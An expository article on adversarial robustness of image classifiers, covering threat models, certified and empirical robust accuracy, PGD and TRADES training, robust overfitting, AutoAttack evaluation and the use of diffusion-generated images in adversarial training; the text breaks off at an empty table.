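# Synthetic training data, robustness and worst-case guarantees in machine learning

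## What robustness means and how it is counted

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. In machine learning, engineers build a classifier by collecting examples with known labels and adjusting the numerical weights of a neural network until its answers match those labels. They then test the network on examples they held back. The usual measure of quality is the share of these it gets right, which estimates how often it will be right on new inputs of the same kind, provided nobody has tampered with them. Robustness is the ability to stay right when someone has tampered with the inputs.

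A model often fails without anyone intending it. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gathers ten datasets in which such shifts arise for ordinary reasons. For example, a tumour detector trained on tissue slides from a few hospitals is used on slides from another hospital, or an animal recogniser is used on pictures from a camera in a new place. Another task is to identify land use from satellite images. A model trained on images from several regions was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, although its training data included both.

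Someone can also cause a failure on purpose with an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, show a photograph of a sloth that a network labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 0.0078, on a scale from 0 to 1, leaves the picture looking the same to a person, but the network then labels it a race car, again with more than 99% confidence.

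*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how a small change to the input can have a large effect. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. The effect grows with the number of values, even though no single value moves by more than ε. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. With ε at about 3% of the range, the sum shifts about as much as if the attacker had pushed 96 of those numbers from one end of their range to the other. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out, and if the weights are roughly equal in size, the typical shift is under 2 on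 the same scale. Trying a model on noisy pictures is therefore a weak test of what an attacker could do to it.

### The threat model

Judging whether a model is robust requires a threat model, which states which changes count. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model by the attacker's goals (any wrong label, or one in particular), knowledge and capabilities. It advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once an attacker learns the secret. In most research on images, the attacker may make any change to an input up to a maximum size, called the perturbation radius and written ε.

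Two measures of the size of a change to an image are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, of which each pixel has three. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. The usual ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this radius lets all 3,072 values in an image change at once, each by up to 8 steps, or about 3% of its range.

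Radii under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are not comparable, which is easy to miss when reading results. A change that moves every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, while a common ℓ2 radius is 36/255, or about 0.14. Within that radius, an attacker can move a single value by 14% of its range, or move every value by about two thirds of 1/255. The second change is about twelve times smaller per value than 8/255, although 36/255 is the larger radius on paper.

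These threat models are narrow. They exclude rotating a picture by a few degrees or putting a sticker on a road sign, because these change some pixels by far more than 8/255. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a model that withstands small pixel changes may still fail against realistic attacks, but they defend testing with small changes because a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. The practice also assumes that a small change never alters what the picture shows. This is nearly true at 8/255, though *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated from a small test with people that about a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label.

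### Four accuracies

For a given network, set of test images and threat model, clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly both unaltered and after every change the threat model allows. Researchers want to know true robust accuracy but can rarely compute it, because each image has far too many permitted changes to try, and for ordinary networks an exact answer can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

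Researchers therefore bound robust accuracy from above and below. For the upper bound, they run a set of attacks, programs that search for a harmful change, and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. The result is called empirical robust accuracy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explain in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that it can only err on the high side, because a stronger, undiscovered attack might make the network misclassify some of those images. For the lower bound, researchers run a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no permitted change can alter the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It can only err on the low side, because a verifier may fail to find a proof even when no permitted change would alter the answer.

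Suppose the network classifies nine of ten test images correctly, attacks break three of those nine, and a verifier proves four safe.

| Images | Unaltered | After the attacks | Verifier | Truly robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | right | proof found | yes |
| 5 and 6 | right | right | no proof | unknown |
| 7 to 9 | right | wrong | no proof | no |
| 10 | wrong | – | – | no |

Clean accuracy is 90%, empirical robust accuracy 60% and certified accuracy 40%. Images 5 and 6 could go either way, so true robust accuracy is 40%, 50% or 60%. The order holds in general. Every image with a valid proof is truly robust, and every truly robust image survives every attack, so certified ≤ true ≤ empirical, whatever the network. If an attack ever broke an image that a verifier had proved safe, there would be a bug in the verifier. (One method, randomized smoothing, yields proofs that hold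 only with a stated high probability, and for it the left-hand inequality carries the same proviso.)

For ordinary networks, the upper limit alone can be enough to determine robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and an empirical robust accuracy of 0% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, so its true robust accuracy at that radius must also be 0%. More often there is a gap between the upper and lower limits, and it tends to widen with the radius. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both limits for BRONet-M, a network whose design restricts how fast its output can change. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 81.1%, and the upper limit comes from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

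| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy after AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 |

At the largest radius, more than a fifth of the test images are like images 5 and 6, which AutoAttack did not break and the proof method could not certify. The network may be robust on them and the proof method too weak to establish it, or AutoAttack may have missed something. We can't tell which from the figures alone. A network can also have a small gap between certified accuracy and accuracy after attack without being a good network. The same paper lists an ℓ∞ result at 8/255 for a network trained from the start to be easy to verify. Its accuracy is 35.3% certified and 35.4% after attack, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly, but its clean accuracy is only 48.9%.

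In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) use two opposite cases to show that being robust and being provably robust are separate properties. A network may be very hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier, which separates the classes with a flat boundary, is easy to verify because a simple formula gives the distance from any input to the boundary, but it is still fragile if that distance is tiny.

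Papers use different terms for the same measures. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for provably robust networks, calls clean accuracy "natural accuracy" and empirical robust accuracy "adversarial accuracy". In other papers, "robust accuracy" without a qualifier often means accuracy measured under attack. Each robustness figure also applies to only one radius. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting accuracy against ε over a range, since two networks that tie at 8/255 may differ considerably at 4/255 or 16/255.

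### The training objective and its two bounds

Training reduces a number called the loss, which is small when the network strongly favours the right label and large when it favours a wrong one. Ordinary training looks for the weights, together written θ, that give the lowest average loss over the data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the threat model inside this average:

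$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, 𝒟 the source of such pairs and 𝒮 the set of permitted changes. In the inner problem, the attacker finds the permitted change δ that produces the highest loss on each image. In the outer problem, the trainer chooses the weights that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. If that average were close to zero, almost no images could be altered by a permitted change so as to fool the network.

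The difficulty is the inner maximum, which is as hard to compute exactly as true robust accuracy, and for the same reason. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out the two available substitutes, one on each side of it:

$$L(\text{at the attacked input}) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L \;\le\; L(\text{from a relaxation})$$

An attack gives the lower bound because it finds a permitted input, and the worst loss must be at least as high as the loss at that input. The worst loss is higher if the search missed a worse input. A relaxation gives the upper bound. It replaces the set of outputs that the network can produce under permitted changes with a larger, simpler set that contains them all. The worst case over the larger set is easy to compute and at least as bad as the real one. It may well be worse, because some outputs in the larger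 set can never occur.

As an invented example, suppose there are only two labels and the right label's score leads by 2.0 on the unaltered image. An attack finds a permitted change that cuts the lead to 0.5, and a relaxation proves that no permitted change can cut it below −0.3. Under the standard cross-entropy loss, which for two labels equals ln(1 + e^(−lead)), the worst loss is then between 0.47 and 0.85. The predicted label changes when the lead turns negative. The attack did not get that far and the relaxation could not rule it out, so this is another undecided image. It would be certified if the relaxation had proved a lower bound of +0.1 on the lead, and broken if the attack had cut the lead to −0.1. Because an attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss, it gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

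Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and certified training minimises the right-hand side, an upper bound. Reducing the lower bound need not reduce the worst-case loss, because the weights may resist one particular attack while a worse input exists nearby. Reducing the upper bound does limit the worst-case loss, but this bound also covers outputs the network cannot produce, and De Palma notes that networks trained purely in this way do noticeably worse on unaltered images.

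### Average-case and worst-case promises

The objective contains both an average and a maximum, and they support different kinds of promise. An average-case promise concerns how often failures happen, and testing on randomly chosen inputs is enough to support it. A worst-case promise is that no failure exists in a stated set, and random testing is close to useless for establishing that. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An attacker does not choose inputs at random, and the difference between average and worst case matters even without an attacker. Kohli and colleagues describe software agents that matched people on average at finding their way through mazes, yet a deliberate search found very simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal.

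A certified accuracy of 70% means that a worst-case guarantee holds for 70% of the test images. For new images, the figure is an average-case estimate, valid only if they come from the same source as the test set. A verifier can still check a new image individually, but without the correct label it can prove only that the model's answer is stable.

### Synthetic data, diffusion models and FID

Training a model on more data can improve it on any of these measures. When real examples are scarce or expensive, researchers use synthetic data, which are training data made by a generative model or a simulator. A generative model learns from a collection of examples to produce new ones like them. A simulator, such as the engine of a driving game, computes examples from rules that people wrote. A real photograph altered by an attack does not count as synthetic here.

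The main generative model for images is the diffusion model, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes as two processes running in opposite directions. The forward process destroys a real image by repeatedly adding a little random noise until only noise is left. In the standard version, given in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), each step multiplies the current image by √(1 − β) and adds Gaussian noise of variance β, where β is a small number fixed in advance for that step. The forward process needs no learning, and because the program added the noise itself, it can use that noise as the correct answer when training a network to remove it. The reverse process makes a new image by starting from pure noise and applying the trained network step by step.

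The usual score for the results is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. A program passes the real and the generated images through Inception, an older image-recognition network, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers. For each of the two sets it computes the mean m of these numbers and their covariance C, a table of how they vary together, and then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_{r}-m_{g}\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(C_{r}+C_{g}-2\big(C_{r}^{1/2}\,C_{g}\,C_{r}^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

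with r for real and g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a table's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and zero means that the means and covariances coincide. Bartoldson and colleagues generated CIFAR-10 images with one diffusion model at several settings: with 5 denoising steps the FID was 35.54, and with 20 steps it was 1.82. As a rough scale of image quality the score does its job, but it is a crude one. *MIND* (2026) points out that two very different sets of images can share the same mean and covariance, and that the estimate is unreliable unless the sample has at least about as many images as there are features, 2,048. The formula also has no place for labels. Swap the labels on all the generated cats and dogs and the FID stays exactly where it was, although a classifier trained on that set would learn to confuse the two.

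## Training against attacks and testing by attack

Adversarial training implements the min-max objective directly. The trainer attacks each training image using the current network, adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the attacked images, and repeats this throughout training. The method is old by the field's standards, but Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) point out in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the networks with the highest empirical robust accuracy still rely on it.

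### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which is a list showing how fast the loss would rise if each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture rose a little. One pass forward through the network and one pass back produce the whole list. Mądry and colleagues then change the image by the rule

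$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every value moves up or down by the same step α, whichever raises the loss. The projection Π brings back any value that has moved too far. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it clips each value to stay within ε of the original and within the range that an image file allows. For example, a colour value of 100 can range from 92 to 108 when ε = 8/255. If the attack starts it at 105 with α = 2/255 and the gradient is positive twice in a row, the value moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection clips to 108.

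The usual settings for CIFAR-10 are ε = 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. One round of training then goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch B of labelled images. Bartoldson and colleagues use 1,024 or 2,048 at a time.
2. Move each image to a random point within ε of the original.
3. Apply the PGD rule ten times with the weights held fixed. Call the resulting change δ.
4. Update the weights at the attacked images, with learning rate η:

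$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Step 4 needs justification because δ depends on the weights. The justification is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a maximum equals the ordinary gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's requirements of a smooth function and an exact maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that the update still lowers the worst-case loss steadily. The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* adds that in practice the update works better the closer the attack comes to the true maximum.

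### What the settings cost

Most of the computing goes into the attack steps. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with ten attack steps takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. A rough count of passes gives a similar figure. Suppose a forward pass, the backward calculation for the image and the backward calculation for the weights each take one unit of compute. An ordinary update then takes three units, and an attack step takes two because it needs no gradient for the weights. Ten attack steps, an update on the attacked image and another on the clean image (which many recipes include) take 26 units, or 8.7 times as many as an ordinary update.

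Training against an attack with too few steps can leave a network vulnerable to stronger attacks. The attack that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size ε. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples at a large radius, the networks fitted that narrow set of examples and had no robustness to PGD. The team chose seven steps of PGD for training. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0% of test images correctly under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, so testing should use more steps than training.

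The step size doesn't affect how much computing the attack needs, but it has to suit the number of steps. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a value by 20/255, which is enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16/255. Ten steps of 0.5/255 can move it by only 5/255, less than a third of that range.

Training a network to resist attacks within a given radius lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained at a radius of 8/255 classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, while the same design reached 95.2% with ordinary training. The network also has to be large, because a boundary that stays clear of a whole box around every image is more complicated than one that only separates the images. They made theirs ten times wider than the standard version. Very small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

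### TRADES

Plain adversarial training offers no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the fact that robust error has two parts. Some images the network gets wrong to begin with. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the decision boundary that a permitted change can push them across. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

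$$L\big(f(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \beta\,\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

Here f(x) is the set of probabilities that the network assigns to the labels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also writes the robustness term as a KL divergence. The left-hand term rewards correct answers on clean images. The KL term rewards answers that stay the same under attack, whether or not they are correct, so it needs no label. PGD finds x′ as before, but by gradient ascent on the divergence. It cannot start from the clean image, where the divergence is at its minimum and the gradient is zero, so Zhang and colleagues first add a little random noise.

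The weight β (1/λ in the paper) sets the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and robustness to attack. The paper trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 at several values of β and attacked it with twenty steps of PGD at a radius of 0.031, about 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
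| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β grows, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5. Bartoldson and colleagues use β = 5.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which such a trade-off is unavoidable. Points lie on a line, and their label alternates between consecutive stretches of length ε. A classifier that follows these labels is always right on clean points but can always be fooled, whereas one that gives the same answer everywhere is right half the time, attacked or not. But in this example a permitted change can alter the true label, which the threat model for photographs is supposed to rule out. The example therefore shows that a conflict is possible, but doesn't establish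 that one exists for photographs at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares published robust models with ordinary ones, finds that the newest robust models have come closer to ordinary clean accuracy, but that the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a version of the task with a hundred classes.

### Robust overfitting

Training for too long can make an adversarially trained network less robust, whereas extra training usually does no harm in ordinary deep learning. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout training. It peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, and then declined to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting.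 On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, further training of a published robust network reduced its robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5% at a radius of 4/255.

Huang and colleagues note that clean accuracy stays stable while robustness drops, so neither the training loss nor an ordinary test reveals the drop. To detect it, the trainer has to attack images held back from training and track accuracy on them during training.

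The remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy on held-back images was highest. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to find that point. On a smaller network, the weights they picked scored 53.1% on the test set, against 53.3% for the best weights from the run. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights or masking patches of the images, did no better than early stopping when training ran to the end. Only extra data, combined with early stopping, gave a clear further gain. Larger networks also overfitted, but their peak robust accuracy was higher.

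The finding also changed the ranking of methods. The published TRADES network had a robust accuracy of 56.6%, and its developers had in effect stopped early. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to completion, it ended at 49.4%. Plain PGD training with early stopping, on the same network design and against the same attack, reached 57.7%. Much of what had looked like progress in the loss function was a matter of when people stopped. (Both of these best figures come from weights chosen on the test set, which flatters them slightly.)

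Weight averaging is a supplement that takes less computation. The trainer keeps a running average of the weights θ, updated after each batch as θ̄ ← τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ, and uses θ̄ as the final network. With τ = 0.995, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues use, the average covers roughly the last 200 updates. Averaging smooths out swings in the weights from one batch to the next and needs only the memory for a second copy. The trainer still has to watch the held-back images, since the average of 200 overfitted networks may well be overfitted.

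### Defences that hid their gradients

So far PGD has served as both the training attack and the test. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust it, because when they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. However, PGD can miss successful attacks when the gradients it follows are misleading.

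Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. Seven of them depended on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. The networks were about as easy to fool as before, but PGD could no longer find the inputs that fooled them. New attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

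One of the defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Its developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy at a radius of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding on the forward pass and a smooth approximation on the backward pass, which made the gradient useful again. Accuracy fell to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

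Another defence resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. Its developers had considered it computationally impossible to attack many random choices at once. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by averaging the gradient over random draws at every step, which cut its accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences whose claimed robustness they could not reduce.

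They concluded that a test must include an adaptive attack, which somebody designs after the defence is complete, knowing how it works and limited only by the threat model. A standard attack may fail because of some detail that an attacker would work around. The defender has to rule out every possible attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. The problem persists in recent work. Huang and colleagues re-tested a 2025 defence that relies on randomness and found that its robust accuracy drops substantially once the attack averages over the random draws.

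Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms that should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step one. The longer search ought to be stronger, so it is probably stuck.
- A black-box attack, which sees only the network's outputs, beats a white-box attack, which also uses its gradients.
- Random sampling within the radius, with 100,000 points or more, finds failures where PGD finds none.
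- Raising the radius considerably does not raise the success rate.
- With no limit on the radius, the attack still fails on some images, although the attacker could then replace the picture altogether.

Any of these signs means the attack needs improving. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that a defence may mask its gradients without showing any of them.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a good attack for each new defence takes skill, and the people with the least incentive to do it well are those who proposed the defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built AutoAttack, which runs without any tuning. They had identified two weaknesses in ordinary PGD. One is the fixed step size. The other is the cross-entropy loss: if a network multiplies all its label scores by 1,000, its answers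 stay the same, but its confidence rounds to 100% and the gradient rounds to zero. Their alternative, the difference of logits ratio, is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where z_y is the score of the right label and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the ratio as it was. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that have survived so far.

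| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on the cross-entropy loss; the step starts at 2ε and halves when progress stalls, resuming from the best point so far | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | the same search with a version of the DLR loss, aiming at one wrong label at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 labels |
| Targeted FAB | looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, which counts if it is within ε | 100 steps for each of 9 labels |
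| Square Attack | makes random changes and keeps those that help, using scores but no gradients | 5,000 queries |

Using a variety of attacks matters more than the strength of any one attack. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test 49 published networks that had no random components, and found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 network had 89% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0% under targeted APGD-DLR; its developers had reported 31%. Robust accuracy fell much less for networks trained with straightforward adversarial training. It dropped from 47.0% to 44.0% for one from Mądry and colleagues, and from 56.4% to 53.1% for the TRADES network.

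*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. The leaderboard fixes the radius for each dataset (for CIFAR-10, 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 under the ℓ2 norm) so that entries are comparable. The organisers run the test themselves instead of taking the developers' figures, and they mark entries that used extra data. They exclude networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop that runs during classification, because no standard test is reliable for these. They concede that excluding these kinds of defence may bias the leaderboard.

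Even within these rules, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. One network's developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%. Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of that reduction after the gradient-based attacks had finished, which is the black-box symptom listed above. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 points, and the leaderboard shows a lower figure wherever an adapted attack has produced one.

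A passed test therefore shows only that the attacks used did not find a failure. The 53.1% for TRADES means that these four attacks, at the effort in the table, found none on about 5,310 of the 10,000 test images. Sometimes a proof can limit how many failures the attacks missed. Croce and Hein tested one classifier of handwritten digits that had been trained for verification. AutoAttack found no failure on 93.96% of the test images, and a verifier had proved that none exists on 93.32%, so at most 64 images in 10,000 remain in doubt. Such proofs are generally hard to obtain for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks.

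## Adding generated images to adversarial training

Rice and colleagues tried several remedies for robust overfitting, and only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues had already given a reason to expect this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), which showed that robust learning can take far more examples than ordinary learning, even on a very simple problem.

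### Why robustness takes more data

The problem has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and each input is a list of d numbers. An input of class y is y·μ plus random noise, where μ is a fixed list whose entries are about 1 in size. The noise on each number has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4). When d is large, the noise on each number is much larger than the signal, so the class can be identified only from the whole list.

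A natural classifier multiplies each of its n training inputs by its label, averages the results to get a list of weights w, and answers with the sign of w·x. One training example is enough to bring its ordinary error to 1% or less, with high probability. But each weight is off by about σ/√n, and with few examples this error makes up most of the weight. An attacker who moves every number by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the right class's score by about ε·d·σ/√n, while the true signal contributes only about d. The classifier withstands the attack if εσ/√n is small, which requires, constants aside,

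$$n \;\gtrsim\; \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \;\approx\; \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

With a million numbers per input and ε = 0.25, that is about 60 examples, against one for ordinary accuracy.

A better algorithm would not help much, because Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning method has a robust error of nearly 50%, which is what a classifier gets by always giving the same answer. How much extra data robustness requires depends on the kind of data, though. In a second example, where every number is +1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds its inputs needs no more data for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. That may be why handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, are an easy case. On CIFAR-10, the team's network classified its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%.

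*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) showed that the additional examples don't need labels. The KL term in TRADES, for example, doesn't use them. In the Gaussian problem, a classifier trained on a few labelled examples can label the rest. Its labels only have to be right somewhat more often than wrong (about 58% of the time is enough for the proof), because the noise averages out and the remaining signal still points along μ. If only half the unlabelled inputs are relevant to the task, the trainer needs twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many in total.

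For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, labelled them with an ordinary classifier, and ran TRADES on the combined set. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, accuracy under their strongest attack was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES network. Ordinary training on the same combined set gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% under attack, so the extra images help robustness only when combined with adversarial training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they removed the labels from 531,000 extra images and still gained 4 to 10 points. Using the true labels added at most one more point.

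Most tasks have no such pool of similar images, and the curators of 80 Million Tiny Images have since withdrawn it over offensive images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) and *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) replaced the extra photographs with images from generative models trained only on the original training set.

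### The recipe

Most later work follows the version in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which works as follows for CIFAR-10.

1. Train a diffusion model on the 50,000 training images, giving it each image's class so that it can later produce images of a requested class. Wang and colleagues used a design called EDM, which needs about 20 denoising steps per image.
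2. Generate five million images, class by class. The requested class serves as the label.
3. Score every generated image with an ordinary classifier trained on the real images, and keep the best-scoring 20% in each class.
4. Make up every training batch from 30% real and 70% generated images.
5. Run TRADES with β = 5, ten attack steps and weight averaging, using a few held-back real images for early stopping.

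With α for the real share of each batch, training minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

with the TRADES loss in place of the plain maximum.

The main alternative to a diffusion model for generating the images is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Sehwag and colleagues trained the same classifier with images from each. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 53.1% without generated images, 52.5% with images from StyleGAN, a leading GAN, and 60.6% with diffusion images. StyleGAN had the better FID score (2.92 against 3.17), so choosing the generator by FID would have led to lower robust accuracy.

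They therefore proposed another measure. It uses a discriminator, a classifier that separates real images from generated ones, and trains it to do so even when an attacker may alter both kinds by up to ε. If R(ε) is its accuracy under attack, the score is

$$\mathrm{ARC} = \int_0^\infty \big(R(\varepsilon)-\tfrac12\big)\,d\varepsilon$$

A low ARC score means that small changes are enough to make real and generated images indistinguishable. The attack is essential because without it, even a four-layer network could identify every generator's images almost perfectly. Sehwag and colleagues ranked seven generators by the robustness of a classifier trained only on their images. ARC reproduced this ranking exactly, while FID was off by 1.7 places on average. Seven generators on one dataset is a small sample, and computing ARC requires adversarially training a discriminator at each of several radii,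 so FID remains the common score.

Gowal and colleagues used a diffusion model that could not take a class as input, so they labelled its images with a classifier that was 95.68% accurate. The images still helped when the classifier was only 74.47% accurate. A standard mid-sized network (WRN-28-10) trained with them reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 54.44% without generated images.

Filtering seems to matter less than the choice of generator. Sehwag and colleagues kept the images that their discriminator rated most realistic and gained 0.2 to 0.5 points over a random choice. Wang and colleagues don't filter when they use more than a million images. There is some theoretical support for keeping images that are easy to classify. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, returned to the Gaussian problem and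 asked where the centres of the generated classes should lie. The best choice is a multiple of μ with ε subtracted from every entry (taking the entries as positive), and the larger the multiple, the lower the robust error. The subtraction reduces the influence of entries in which the classes barely differ, since an attacker could cancel those differences, and the multiple moves the classes apart. Their method steers the diffusion model towards such images to make each one more useful for training. They estimate that generating the 100 million images in Gowal and colleagues' largest experiment takes more than 99 GPU-days.

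**Share of real images.** Real images come from the right distribution, but there are few of them, and the network soon memorizes them. The better the generator, the smaller the share of real images should be. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues varied this share for a vision transformer, a type of network that needs a lot of data, using a pool of 50 million EDM images. They measured robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with forty steps of PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

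| Generated share of each batch | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
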